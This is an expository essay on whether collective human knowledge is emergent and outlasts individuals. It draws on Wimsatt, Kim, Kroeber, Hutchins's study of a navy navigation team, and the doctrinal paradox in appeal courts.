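# Collective human knowledge as an emergent process that outlasts individual minds

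## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Collective knowledge is knowledge that people ascribe to a group, a tradition or a civilisation and not only to its individual members. People often say, for example, that surgeons know how to transplant a heart, though no surgeon can do it alone, and that chemists know the melting points of many thousands of substances, though no chemist has memorised them all. Philosophers, anthropologists, cognitive scientists and historians of science have long disagreed about whether such statements are only shorthand for facts about individuals. On the bolder reading, a group, a science or a civilisation can know more than any of its members. Its knowledge depends on how its members are organised as well as on what each of them knows, and it persists as members are replaced.

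Much of the difficulty with the claim comes from two ambiguous words. "Knowledge" can mean several things, and a group can have one of them without the others. "Emergent" is the usual word for what a group has over and above its members. Few people dispute its modest meaning, but its strong meaning may not be coherent.

### Four things called knowledge

Philosophers have mostly studied knowledge as true belief held for good reasons, such as a traveller's belief that the last train leaves at ten. Tacit knowledge is skill that a person may be unable to put into words, such as the ability to ride a bicycle. Recorded content, such as a printed timetable, stays on the page whether or not anyone is reading it, and the philosopher Karl Popper gave it a realm of its own, "world 3". Understanding is the grasp of why something is true or why it works, which many people lack even when they know that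 it works.

A village bakery might have made sourdough for three generations. Its bakers have the skill to make the loaf every morning, and a notebook by the oven gives quantities and times. After thousands of batches, they also believe, with good reason, that dough left overnight in a cool room makes a better loaf than dough rushed in a warm one, but they cannot explain why. None of them has heard of the wild yeasts and bacteria in the starter, so the bakery as a group does not understand its bread.

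If the whole staff retired at once and a bank clerk took over with the notebook, all the recorded content would survive but the skill would be lost, because "knead until it feels right" doesn't help someone who has never felt properly kneaded dough. The notebook may also contain a mistake that every baker had learned to ignore, such as the claim that salt feeds the yeast (salt slows it down), in which case it records something nobody in the bakery ever believed.

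Even careful writers confuse these senses. "The modern schoolboy knows more than Aristotle," the American anthropologist Alfred Kroeber wrote in *The Superorganic* (1917), but he denied that this gives the boy any fraction of Aristotle's intellect. That is a fair remark about talent. But the boy's advantage lies mainly in the number of true things he believes, most of them because a teacher told him. It is far less clear that he understands more than Aristotle did.

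### A heap and a machine

A heap of stones may weigh a tonne although no stone in it does, so the heap has a property that none of its parts has. In *Emergence* (2006), a review of the varieties of emergence, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim called a similar case, a one-kilogram statue, "a pretty tame affair". A better definition of emergence has to distinguish the heap's weight from the kind of property people have in mind when they say a whole is more than the sum of its parts.

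In *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, William Wimsatt (2006), a philosopher of biology at Chicago, sets out four conditions a property must meet to be a mere sum, and counts any property that fails to meet all four as emergent. The property must stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for others of the same kind. Adding or removing parts may change its amount but not its character. It must also stay the same when someone divides the whole into sub-groups and puts it together again. Finally, the parts must neither help nor hinder one another in producing it.

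Weight passes the test because the weight of the heap is W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ, whatever the order or bracketing of the terms. The heap's stability fails because moving one stone from the bottom to the top may make it collapse. The working of a machine also fails. Wimsatt's example is an electronic oscillator, in which a coil, a capacitor and a resistor, joined in a closed loop to a voltage source, produce a regular oscillation that none of them shows alone. The oscillation disappears if they are wired differently, but an engineer who has the circuit diagram and the values of the components can calculate its frequency. In an earlier article, *Aggregativity*, Wimsatt took this to be how most scientists use the word "emergent". On that usage, a property can be emergent even though the parts and their arrangement together explain it completely.

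The test gives some unexpected results when the parts are people. A pub quiz team with one member who knows football, one who knows opera and one who knows rivers can answer more questions than any member alone. Yet seating them in a different order, or having them confer in different pairs, doesn't change the set of questions that at least one of them can answer. Wimsatt allowed that in some contexts a logical "or" may combine the parts instead of literal addition. The team therefore counts as an aggregate, even though it knows more than any member.

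An average also looks like a heap, because it is the same in whatever order the numbers are added. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (Whiten, Biro and colleagues, 2022) recounts Francis Galton's finding that visitors to a county fair varied widely in their guesses about the weight of an ox, yet the average was within 1% of the truth. But Wimsatt warns that a property can seem independent of arrangement only because a particular arrangement has been assumed. A chain of ideal amplifiers multiplies a signal by the same total in any order, but only if they are all wired in a line. If some are wired in parallel, the order matters. Similarly, the average of people's guesses is accurate only under a certain arrangement of people. Galton's visitors wrote their guesses on separate tickets. Had they shouted them across the ring, later guesses might well have followed earlier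 ones, and the average might have been worse.

Whiten and colleagues describe an experiment in which sticklebacks had to find their way through a structured tank to a food patch and then swim through a small hole to reach the food. Some shoals combined fish trained only in the route with fish trained only in the hole. These shoals got more fish into the feeder, and did so faster, than shoals whose trained fish had all learned the same half of the task. If the trained fish from a mixed shoal were kept in separate tanks, none would have the whole solution, though each would still have its half.

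A property can easily count as emergent in this sense. Wimsatt thought that hardly anything besides mass, energy, momentum and net charge meets all four conditions for a mere sum. Calling a group's knowledge emergent is therefore not very informative, and it is more useful to know which rearrangements make a difference and how large it is. People are also harder to study this way than coils and capacitors. The biologist Richard Levins, whose work Wimsatt was building on, distinguished engineered systems, whose parts an investigator can fully describe in isolation, from evolved ones, whose parts have developed together and may not separate cleanly. Colleagues who have trained one another for years seem more like an evolved system, and what each of them knows may depend on who else is present.

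### Strong emergence and Kim's objection

The British philosophers who made emergence a movement in the early twentieth century, including C. D. Broad and Samuel Alexander, held the view known as strong emergence. They thought that some wholes, above all conscious minds, have properties that nobody could deduce even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement, and that these properties introduce new causal powers. *Making Sense of Emergence* (Kim, 1999) describes these as powers to "influence and control the direction of the lower-level processes" from which the properties arise.

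Even the strong version keeps the whole tied to its parts. Broad agreed that silver and chlorine, combined in the right proportions and relations, always give the properties of silver chloride. This tie is called supervenience. Applied to groups, it means that the state of a group cannot differ unless something about its members, their relations or their tools differs. Two bakeries that matched in all these respects would be able to bake the same things. Knowledge also depends on the world outside the group, since a village's belief that the ford is safe counts as knowledge only if the ford is safe. Supervenience does not explain why the tie holds, and Kim pointed out that materialists and several kinds of dualist can all accept it while giving quite different explanations.

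Kim objects that supervenience makes the new powers redundant. His original argument concerns minds and brains, but it can be applied to a hospital. Suppose the hospital's collective knowledge that a drug is dangerous (M) produces a new collective state, a policy against prescribing it (M\*). The policy exists only if there are changes among people, such as doctors writing different prescriptions, pharmacists refusing the old ones, and a line in the manual being changed. Together, these changes are P\*. P\* is enough for the policy to exist, whatever happened earlier, so M can produce the policy only by producing P\*. A fact about the group must therefore act downwards on individuals.

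But M has a base, P, consisting of who has read which report, who has told whom and what is in the files. P is enough for M, so if M is enough for P\*, P is too. M is not an intermediate cause between P and P\*, because P does not cause M in the way that one event causes a later one. So either P alone caused P\*, or every event of this kind has two complete causes. Kim found the second option highly implausible, and it would in any case leave emergent properties with no distinctive contribution.

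Kim's argument has not ended the debate. Macdonald and Macdonald, in *Emergence and Downward Causation*, try to refute it with a different metaphysics of mental causation, and Wilson (2024), in *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, still describes emergent things as dependent on their physical base but partly autonomous, including causally. The outcome matters very little for collective knowledge. Someone who calls a bakery's skill emergent in Wimsatt's sense claims no power beyond those of the bakers working together in a certain way with their oven and notebook. Kim's argument is a problem only for someone who thinks that a civilisation controls its members by a force of its own.

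### The three questions

The claim about collective knowledge breaks up into three questions, and a case may get a yes to one and a no to another.

Researchers can test whether a group's knowledge goes beyond that of every member by looking for one person who holds all of it. The test has to use the same sense of "knowledge" for the person as for the group. For example, if the claim is that a bakery's staff can together bake a loaf, the test is whether any one of them could bake it alone. Finding that none of them understands the loaf would not answer that question.

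Researchers can test whether collective knowledge depends on organisation by keeping the same people, with the same individual knowledge, but changing who talks to whom or who does which job. They can then see whether the group can still do its work.

One way to test the claim is to replace a group's members and see whether its knowledge survives. Homing pigeons allow an unusually clean test. In an experiment that Whiten and colleagues report, researchers tracked two birds on repeated flights home, then replaced one with a bird that had never flown the route. They then replaced the more experienced bird in the new pair, and repeated this several times. Neither original bird remained after the second replacement, but the routes kept getting straighter, so some knowledge of the way home had passed from pair to pair and improved.

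Knowledge can outlast individuals without being emergent, and the reverse is also possible. If each cook teaches a family sauce in full to the next, it survives any number of replacements, but it is never more than one person can know. A jazz quartet's way of playing may be beyond any single member because it depends entirely on how the four listen to one another, yet it may end the night the drummer leaves.

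The claim that knowledge outlasts individual minds could mean that it outlasts each mind or that it outlasts all of them. A living language outlasts each of its speakers, but it does not follow that it would outlast all of them. The pigeons show only that knowledge can outlast each particular mind. To show that it can outlast all minds, one would need a reason to think that a library still contains knowledge when nobody is left to read it, which is a much stranger idea. Kroeber went as far as anyone in detaching civilisation from individuals, but still held that it "exists only in and through living members of the species".

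### From Pascal to Kroeber

The idea goes back at least to about 1647, when Blaise Pascal drafted a preface to an unfinished treatise on the vacuum. In it he proposed thinking of all human beings across the centuries as one man who lives for ever and never stops learning. Pascal used this comparison to argue that it is perverse to defer to the ancients about physics as though they represented the man's old age, when they belong to his childhood.

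Comparing humanity to a single person captures how knowledge accumulates, but not how it is organised. A person usually still knows today what he learned yesterday, whereas one generation has to teach the next. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry raised a more general doubt in *Is There a Social Mind?* (1922). He observed that an alphabet is not a collective letter and an army is not a collective soldier, so a whole made of men need not be a man, nor a whole made of minds a mind. He left the question open, though, because some organisms do seem to consist of organisms.

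Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician living in London, wrote *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), which is famous for its claim that private vices bring public benefits. In the second part, published in 1729, he argued that we credit to individual genius what crafts such as shipbuilding owe to long stretches of time and "the Experience of many Generations", whose members all had about the same ability. Researchers now study this as cumulative culture. The Oxford thesis *Private Vices, Public Benefits* connects Mandeville's evolutionary account of institutions with his medical training, particularly his view of how the Hippocratic rules of diet and regimen had developed.

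Émile Durkheim turned the idea into a rule of method. He wrote in 1895 that sociologists should look for the cause of a social fact among earlier social facts, not in the states of individual minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* quotes this passage as a founding statement. Durkheim later compared society to bronze, whose hardness is in neither the copper nor the tin. Wimsatt's modest sense of emergence covers the bronze comparison but not the rule, which excludes individual minds from the explanation.

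Kroeber's 1917 essay "The Superorganic" went furthest. It treats tradition as a message and the person as only its messenger. Its main evidence is a long list of simultaneous discoveries. Alexander Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of the telephone within hours of each other. Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. In 1900, three botanists rediscovered Mendel's work on heredity within weeks of each other, after it had been ignored for 35 years. Kroeber inferred that the state of a civilisation fixes what its members will discover, and that if the three botanists had missed Mendel's work, others would have announced it within the year.

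The list supports the weaker claim that, for many discoveries, several people would have done equally well. It does not count the discoveries that only one person made. The linguist Edward Sapir objected at once that Kroeber had chosen examples that favoured his case. In *Do We Need a "Superorganic"?*, Sapir (1917) argued that inventions and scientific theories converge largely because the world they describe is the same for everyone, a constraint that religion and art do not share. The law of New Orleans, too, would probably be different if there had been no Napoleon. Alexander Goldenweiser similarly held that innovators contribute something of their own individuality to civilisation, according to *Responses to the Superorganic* (2013), an account of the dispute on the anthropology blog Savage Minds. Sapir also saw no need for a new social "force". He seems to have had much the stronger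 case on this point, and Kim's argument shows how hard such a force would be to defend.

### The individualist's case

Sapir's complaint is related to methodological individualism, the view in the social sciences that social facts should be explained by the actions, beliefs and relations of individuals. Max Weber introduced it as a precept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*, the social scientist must show how a social phenomenon results from what individuals do, and then explain their actions by the intentions behind them. The view is attractive because "the market panicked" is barely an explanation until someone adds who sold, what they had heard and why selling seemed sensible to them.

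J. W. N. Watkins stated the doctrine most sharply in a 1957 article, *Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences*. Watkins argued that explaining inflation by full employment is only a half-way explanation, and that a rock-bottom one goes on to people's dispositions, beliefs, resources and relations to one another. On this view, a particular "configuration" of individuals produces a social event. A configuration includes how the individuals are organised, so an individualist of this kind can accept everything in Wimsatt's test. Watkins did rule out superhuman factors, such as a long economic wave that continues by itself regardless of what people want and know.

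So individualism can be true even if a group knows more than its members, or would know something different if they were rearranged. Refuting it would take two groups alike in people, relations and tools but different in their collective state, and nobody has produced such a pair. *Methodological individualism* (2008), a post on the philosophy blog Understanding Society, distinguishes the demand that social theories reduce to theories about individuals from the less restrictive view that the social supervenes on individuals. Serious critics object to the demand for reduction. Maurice Mandelbaum asked in the 1950s how anyone could, without mentioning banks, explain to a stranger why a teller hands over money in return for a slip of paper. An explanation based on individuals' beliefs still refers to institutions if those beliefs are about institutions.

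If a practice stays the same while every person in it changes, an accurate account of the people present on a given day also leaves out what stayed constant. An individualist can answer that each newcomer learned the practice from somebody, and that this chain of lessons is the explanation. Whether that is enough depends on how much of the result comes from the lessons and how much from tools, records and the division of work. An observer can write down most of who knew what and who told whom among a dozen people working in one room, but can't compile the full list for a science or a nation.

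## A navigation team that lost its compass

Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, came close to making such a list for the navigation team of a warship. He found the subject by accident in November 1980, when he was aboard a US Navy ship to study the crew who ran its steam engines. He visited the bridge near the end of the trip and found the navigators' work more interesting. In 1984 he went back to sea to study how individuals think at work, and after his first period aboard he realized how much of the thinking was spread across the team. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) therefore takes the whole team as his unit of study. The team served on an amphibious helicopter carrier that he calls the USS Palau. He changed the names of the ship and its crew, but transcribed their conversations from audio recordings.

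The book is the standard account of distributed cognition, an approach that treats people, their tools and their records as one information-processing system. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh (2000) argue in *Distributed cognition* that a process is cognitive because of how its parts work together, whether or not they are all inside one person's head. On that view, a ship's bridge is as legitimate a subject for cognitive science as a brain.

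### How the team fixes a position

A bearing is the direction of an object, in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 045°, or north-east, the ship is somewhere on the line that runs south-west from the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. One person can do this alone, and usually does all the navigation on the open sea. Near land the ship needs a new position every few minutes, and Seifert and Hutchins (1989) explain in *Learning from Error* that the work may then be too much for one person.

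On the Palau a team of up to ten took over, and usually fixed the position every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996), a set of reviews of Hutchins's book, describes the cycle. One man announces the moment of the fix over the intercom. Two bearing takers stand outside, one on each side of the ship. They find three landmarks through alidades, telescopic sights with a hairline across a compass scale, and read off the bearings. They report these by telephone to a recorder on the bridge, who logs them and repeats them aloud. The plotter then uses a hoey, a tool like a protractor, to draw three lines on the chart. Meanwhile another man measures the depth of the water.

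Very little of the calculation takes place in anyone's head. The gyrocompass, which finds true north with a spinning wheel, feeds the scale in the alidade, so a bearing taker need not work out which way he is facing. He has to recognise the landmark, line up the hairline and read three digits. The log keeps the numbers, so nobody has to remember them. With the chart and the hoey, the plotter can solve the geometry by lining up an edge and drawing, without trigonometry. Done in the right order, these steps give the ship's position, yet Hutchins called each one "a trivial task for the person who performs it", in a passage quoted in Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*

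Hutchins argued that such tools change people's tasks rather than amplify their mental powers. A chart gives the plotter a task that calls for a good eye and a steady hand, without making him better at trigonometry. Hutchins compared the crew with traditional Micronesian navigators, who work out their position without charts. They judge their progress by how islands beside their route line up with the paths of the sun and stars, and they picture the islands that are out of sight. The navigator therefore does much more of the calculation in his head.

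Two lines are enough to locate the ship, but the plotter always draws three. They form a small triangle, and its size shows how well the bearings agree. At two nautical miles, a one-degree error in a bearing moves its line by about 65 metres (3,704 m × tan 1°). A ten-degree error from a misread digit moves it by about 650 metres, which makes the triangle far too big. Seifert and Hutchins watched teams on several ships. The teams made errors at a surprisingly high rate, but they caught and corrected virtually all of them before they reached the officer steering the ship.

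The bearing takers were not good at catching their own mistakes. They could have noticed when a number pointed to an implausible part of the harbour, but they tended to work like "meter readers", as Seifert and Hutchins put it, and passed on the digits. The plotter was more likely to notice because he had to turn the digits back into a direction. If a bearing taker and the plotter had swapped jobs, the new plotter might have been the one who caught more errors, since what each man noticed depended largely on his job.

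### The correction sum

As the Palau was entering San Diego harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled its gyrocompass. *USCG Cable Ship Pequot*, an account of a US Coast Guard vessel, describes similar equipment. With a working gyrocompass, the operator reads a landmark's true bearing directly from a compass card. Without one, he can use a fixed outer ring to read only the relative bearing, which is the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow.

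To convert a relative bearing into a true one, the team needed to know where the bow was pointing, and for this they had to fall back on a magnetic compass. A magnetic compass has two errors. Variation is the angle between magnetic north and true north, which depends on where the ship is. Deviation comes from the magnetism of the ship itself and changes with its heading, so navigators look it up in a table. Taking out these errors is what navigators call "correcting", according to *Compass Conversions*, a chapter of navigation instruction. The whole sum is

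true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

Easterly errors count as positive and westerly ones as negative, and the navigator subtracts 360° whenever the total goes past it.

Suppose the compass heading is 340°, the deviation is 2° west and the variation is 14° east. A bearing taker reports a tower at 072° from the bow. Its true bearing is 72 + 340 − 2 + 14 = 424, or 064° after subtracting 360. The arithmetic is easy, but the team needs three bearings for every fix and has to make another fix three minutes later, while a large ship keeps moving through a narrow channel.

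Grouping the terms reduces the labour. Only the relative bearing differs between landmarks, since the other three terms are the same for every bearing taken at the same moment. A man who works through the whole sum for each landmark makes three additions each time, or nine for a fix on three landmarks. If he first adds the three shared terms, he gets the ship's true heading, 340 − 2 + 14 = 352. He then needs one more addition per landmark, so relative bearings of 072°, 145° and 290° become 064°, 137° and 282°, and the fix takes five additions in all. Grouping also makes the work easier to split, because one man can prepare the subtotal while another waits for the bearings, and only one number has to pass between them.

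Four numbers can be added two at a time in fifteen different groupings, only three of which combine the three shared terms first. If either of two men can do each of the three additions, there are 15 × 2³ = 120 ways to organise the sum, not counting the choice of who reads the compass or looks up the deviation. All 120 give the same true bearing, so by Wimsatt's test the answer is a mere sum. The time needed to reach it and the chance of an error, however, depend on the arrangement.

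### Who found the better arrangement

In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) calls the team's next steps a "rather chaotic search". They tried different ways of doing the sum and of splitting it between them. Eventually they settled into a stable routine in which they grouped the terms and two men shared the work. Hutchins judged this to be just the kind of solution one would hope for from a good designer.

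Nobody planned the team's new division of mental work, although people usually assume that an outsider or the workers themselves plan such changes. Hutchins found that conscious thought explained some of what the team did, but the division of work arose because each man adjusted to whatever his own part of the job seemed to require at that moment. He concluded that the solution was "discovered by the organization itself" before any participant discovered it, though the men may have recognised it, and so learned it, once it was in place.

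One man, waiting for a bearing with the heading in front of him, might add the deviation to pass the time. The other would then have one fewer number to deal with, and on the next bearing he might wait for the combined figure instead of asking for its parts. After a few rounds the shared terms would be grouped together, though neither man had thought about how to minimise the number of additions. A path forms across a lawn in much the same way, when many people take the shortest way to the same gate.

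Hutchins's evidence is weakest where he infers what the crew had in mind from what they said and did. Even if a recording shows that nobody proposed the new arrangement aloud, someone may have noticed between bearings that it was quicker to add the heading first and been too busy to mention it. The evidence also comes from a single episode with one team. Still, it would be surprising if a busy crew had silently planned the whole scheme and then arrived at it in such a disorderly way.

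Even so, the word "discovered" is a little too strong. A person who discovers a quicker method can usually recognise it as quicker and use it again elsewhere. The team did have a better method, and its members kept to it because it suited them, but the episode can be explained without assuming that the team as a whole recognised anything. It is safer to say that the arrangement existed and worked before anyone had described it. This is still interesting, because it means a group can acquire a skill that none of its members yet understands as a skill.

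### How newcomers learn the work

Navigation teams constantly lose experienced members and replace them with beginners. Seifert and Hutchins argue that any such team must work out positions while also training new members. A beginner starts with the simplest tasks, collecting the bearings. As he improves, he moves on to processing them, for example by plotting, and a newer member takes his old job.

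His career therefore follows the same route as a bearing, from the sight to the log and then to the chart. When a mistake reaches the plotter, he has probably done the job in which someone made it, and has a good idea of how it happened. Seifert and Hutchins think nobody designed the system to have this advantage. The overlap also protects the team when someone falls short, making it "very robust in the face of individual component failure", according to AcaWiki's summary of *The technology of team navigation*.

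Seifert and Hutchins give an example of how the teaching works. At noon, with the ship due west of the harbour entrance, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship could travel in an hour and marked off four times that distance from the harbour entrance. A more experienced quartermaster, as the navy calls its navigation specialists, pointed out that a ship that went west as far as that mark could not be back by 1600. The novice had forgotten the journey home. If the ship was already one hour's sailing from the harbour, it had three hours to spare and could use only half of that time, an hour and a half, to go farther west. The quartermaster could see at a glance both this and which simpler problem the novice had solved by mistake.

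Such lessons are possible only because others can see and hear the novice at work. Someone must also have time to teach. In busy periods people make more mistakes and have less attention to spare for one another's, and a correction may be no more than a complaint that teaches the novice nothing. On some ships a qualified navigator stays out of the calculation and watches for errors. This leaves one fewer person to do the work, but someone is always free to compare the result with the view outside.

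### Is the team thinking?

Hutchins applied words such as "remembering" to the team and meant them literally. Blomberg cites the sociologist Graham Button, who objected that this vocabulary is redundant. Button admired the fieldwork, but he thought a reader could remove all the talk of cognition from Hutchins's account and still understand what the navigators were doing. Sociologists had been explaining how people divide and coordinate their work long before cognitive scientists took an interest.

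The obvious answer to Button is an example of something the cognitive approach has helped people notice. Hollan and colleagues offer the airspeed indicator in an airliner. Hutchins found that pilots rarely think of their speed as a number. They look at where the needle is on a round dial relative to the speeds that matter for the flight. Designers who replaced the dial with a moving digital tape unknowingly removed the features that pilots used, and a picture of the old dial later returned in the Boeing 737-700. An observer who asked only which pilot had which duty would probably have missed this. A good sociologist might have caught it without calling the cockpit a cognitive system, so the example shows that the vocabulary is useful but not that it is indispensable. In any case, Button objects to how Hutchins describes the bridge, and the objection doesn't affect the facts of what happened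 there.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa object instead that being coupled to a thinker does not make something part of the thinking. A climber may depend on a rope for every metre of a route, but the rope isn't climbing. Similarly, a plotter may be unable to do his job without a chart, though all the thinking is his. According to Blomberg, Adams and Aizawa accept that distributed cognition describes a kind of naturally occurring computation. They deny that it is cognition because they think cognition has a distinguishing mark that, in fact, only brain processes have. Robert Rupert, another philosopher, likewise holds that thinking can depend heavily on tools and surroundings without extending into them, a view compatible with everything Hutchins saw on the bridge.

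Adams and Aizawa say only that thinking has always been in a brain, not that it has to be, so Hollan and colleagues' view that location is irrelevant is not enough to answer them. *Recognizing group cognition* (Theiner, Allen and Goldstone, 2010) avoids the search for a distinguishing mark of thinking and discusses particular abilities, such as solving problems and remembering. If researchers have a reasonable test for one of these abilities in a person, they can try the same test on a group. The Palau's team would do well on a test of detecting errors, since it produced good positions even when some bearings were wrong. Adams and Aizawa could answer that the plotter detected the errors, with a triangle to help him. That seems right for a single error, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why so few errors got through, because this also depended on who had done which job before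 and who was within earshot.

Blomberg also questions where the team begins and ends. On one proposal, a system is a single unit if its parts exchange much more with each other than with the world outside. But the telephone line from the bearing takers to the bridge carries little more than the name of a landmark and three digits, so by that standard the team is several units. Its outer boundary is also unclear. In a gCaptain forum discussion of Hutchins's work, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner confirms the account from experience on navy bridges between 1972 and 1987, but adds that a second team elsewhere on the ship was plotting the position by radar at the same time. The sociologist Bruno Latour, one of the reviewers in Keller and Bazerman, went further and pointed out that some of the landmarks were there because of the chart, put up by the same body of engineers and cartographers.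 These unclear boundaries make it harder to argue that the team is a mind, but they matter much less to the weaker claim that it has a skill, because a skill doesn't need a sharp boundary.

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, proposed a middle position, that cognition can be distributed without there being a distributed knower. He called the bridge a cognitive system because it produces knowledge, which it does every few minutes. He accepted this use of "cognition" because it is a specialist's word that specialists may define as they like. But he would not say that the system itself believes or remembers anything. In his view, the plotter knows where the ship is, and perhaps one or two others do, but the knowledge is not on the chart or spread through the team.

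One reply is that the plotter's knowledge is not all his own. He knows the ship's position only because two men outside lined up the right landmarks and read the scale properly, and he did not see them do it. Giere can accept this, because people who rely on others for much of what they know still know it. His position is harder to apply to the arrangement that the team found after the breakdown. If Hutchins is right, the team briefly had a better way to do the sum that nobody on board could have described. Giere can say that nobody knew the arrangement then. That is true if knowledge means belief, but it leaves out the skill that the team was already using.

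### The three questions on the bridge

The plotter knows the ship's position, and the senior men know the method because they have worked their way through the jobs. The team's knowledge goes beyond each member's only in that the team can take bearings on both sides of the ship, log them and plot them every three minutes, which no member could do alone.

That ability depends on organisation. The breakdown came close to an ideal test of this, because the same people floundered at first and coped later with the same instruments. But the crew had also been practising their arithmetic, which would have made them faster under any arrangement. Hutchins also ran computer simulations of communities of simple neural networks, in which he could change the pattern of communication without fatigue affecting the results. He found that more communication did not always make a community perform better.

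The ordinary routine survives changes of crew as long as people leave a few at a time. If the whole team left at once, its successors would still have the charts, instruments and manuals, and a school could teach them each separate skill. They would lack the habits of working together, which Seifert and Hutchins say people can generally learn only on the job. The arrangement that the crew improvised in San Diego harbour was more fragile. No sequence of jobs taught it to newcomers, and a crew with a working gyrocompass had no reason to use it. Another crew could have benefited from it only if one of the men had realised what they had been doing and told somebody.

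## Courts and markets that reach results no member reached

Unlike the crew of the Palau, who had no written rule for dividing up the correction sum, appeal courts have rules for combining several judges' opinions into one decision, and anyone can apply them by hand. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), law professors at New York University, pointed out that judging on appeal is a group process, and complained that theories of judging neither explained this nor took it into account.

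Their standard example is a claim for breach of contract. A defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it, and not otherwise. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, imagine three judges who vote like this:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

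Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. X thinks there was a contract and the defendant did what it prohibited, so X finds him liable. Y agrees about what the defendant did but thinks there was no contract. Z thinks there was a contract but the defendant didn't break it. Y and Z therefore both reject liability, and all three judges have reasoned correctly. If the court counts the votes on liability, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts the votes on each issue and then applies the law to the results, he loses, because one majority thinks there was a contract and another thinks he did what it prohibited. Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox.

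*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a case in which a group reaches a result that none of its members accepts. Three workers who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. Each will vote for the sacrifice if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable, but not otherwise. Each worker accepts two of these premises and rejects the third, and each rejects a different one. Every premise therefore has majority support, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice. If they vote on the premises and let those results decide the matter, the group approves the sacrifice. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma.

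### Why no even-handed rule avoids it

A group might hope to escape the dilemma with a better voting rule, such as a two-thirds majority. List and Pettit proved that this is hopeless if the rule has to meet four requirements:

- It must work for any combination of opinions, provided that each member is rational. A rational member has a yes or no for every question, never accepts both a claim and its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims he accepts. This requirement is called universal domain.
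- It must give the same result if members swap their opinions with one another, so that nobody's vote has special weight. This is anonymity.
- The group's answer to a question must depend only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question. This is systematicity.
- The group's own answers must be rational in the same sense as a member's.

According to the theorem, no rule meets all four conditions once the questions include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denial of that claim.

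For three judges, the table of votes is enough to prove it. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts. Two judges accept the contract, two accept the breach, one accepts "both", and two accept "not both". The court has to accept either "both" or "not both". If two supporters are enough for "not both", they are also enough for the contract and for the breach, so the court accepts each while denying that both hold. If the court accepts "both", two supporters were too few for "not both", so they are also too few for the contract or the breach, and the court accepts "both" while rejecting each part.

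The same argument covers any larger odd number of judges. If one judge in each extra pair accepts both claims and the other accepts neither, each side gains one vote on every question, and the majorities stay the same. With an even number, half the judges may accept "both" and half "not both", and no rule of this kind can break the tie.

Real groups therefore give something up. List and Pettit explain that majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those voting yes are at one end, because the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle. A company may give up anonymity by letting its directors settle conflicts. A court that votes on the premises and deduces the conclusion gives up systematicity. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) suggest that judges who face the paradox should hold a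 "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more.

A small change to the table shows what giving up systematicity involves. Suppose the court decides issue by issue, and Judge Z changes his mind about both issues. He now thinks that the defendant's conduct would have been a breach, but that there was no valid contract. He still rejects liability, so every judge's vote on liability is the same as before. But only one judge now thinks the contract was valid, so the defendant wins. The votes on liability, in the last column of the table, therefore don't determine the court's decision.

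Supervenience still holds, because two courts with the same votes on every issue and the same procedure must reach the same decision. But the decision is emergent in Wimsatt's sense, because it depends on whether the court combines the votes issue by issue or judge by judge.

A result that no member reached might be a mistake, so it doesn't count as knowledge without some reason to trust the procedure. Suppose each judge independently has an 80% chance of being right about each issue. If there was a contract and a breach, a single judge finds the defendant liable 64% of the time. Three judges reach that result 70% of the time if they vote on liability and 80% if they vote issue by issue. If there was a contract but no breach, a single judge is right 84% of the time, a vote on liability 93% and a vote by issue 91%. The group does better than one judge in both cases, but which procedure is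 better depends on the facts the court has to establish. If the judges are right less than half the time on some issue, a majority vote on it is even less likely to be right than a single judge.

An individualist can correctly reply that judges cast the votes, lawyers designed the procedure, and nothing else took part in the decision. But this overstates the designers' role. If nobody had noticed that the two ways of counting could conflict, nobody chose between them with the conflict in mind. The individualist then has to explain the decision as an unintended consequence of what many people did, which is still a good individualist explanation.

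### Rulings that outlive the judges

A group's earlier decisions also limit its later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it votes in September on whether to cut other spending, its decision must be consistent with the first two or revise one of them, even if different members attend each meeting.

Common-law courts, such as those of England and the United States, do this systematically, because lower courts must follow a higher court's ruling on a point of law, which is called a precedent. Suppose the three judges in the contract case ruled, by two votes to one, that an exchange of emails can make a contract. Thirty years later, when all three have retired, another defendant breaks a promise he made by email. The lower court's judges may all think the old ruling was wrong, but they have to accept it.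 They decide only whether there was a breach, and they find the defendant liable by combining their answer with the retired judges' ruling.

A famous example is *Donoghue v Stevenson*, which the House of Lords decided in 1932. A woman said that she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. The judges held, by three votes to two, that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to the final consumer of its product. Lawyers still rely on that rule, though all five judges died decades ago and the parties settled before anyone had proved that there was a snail.

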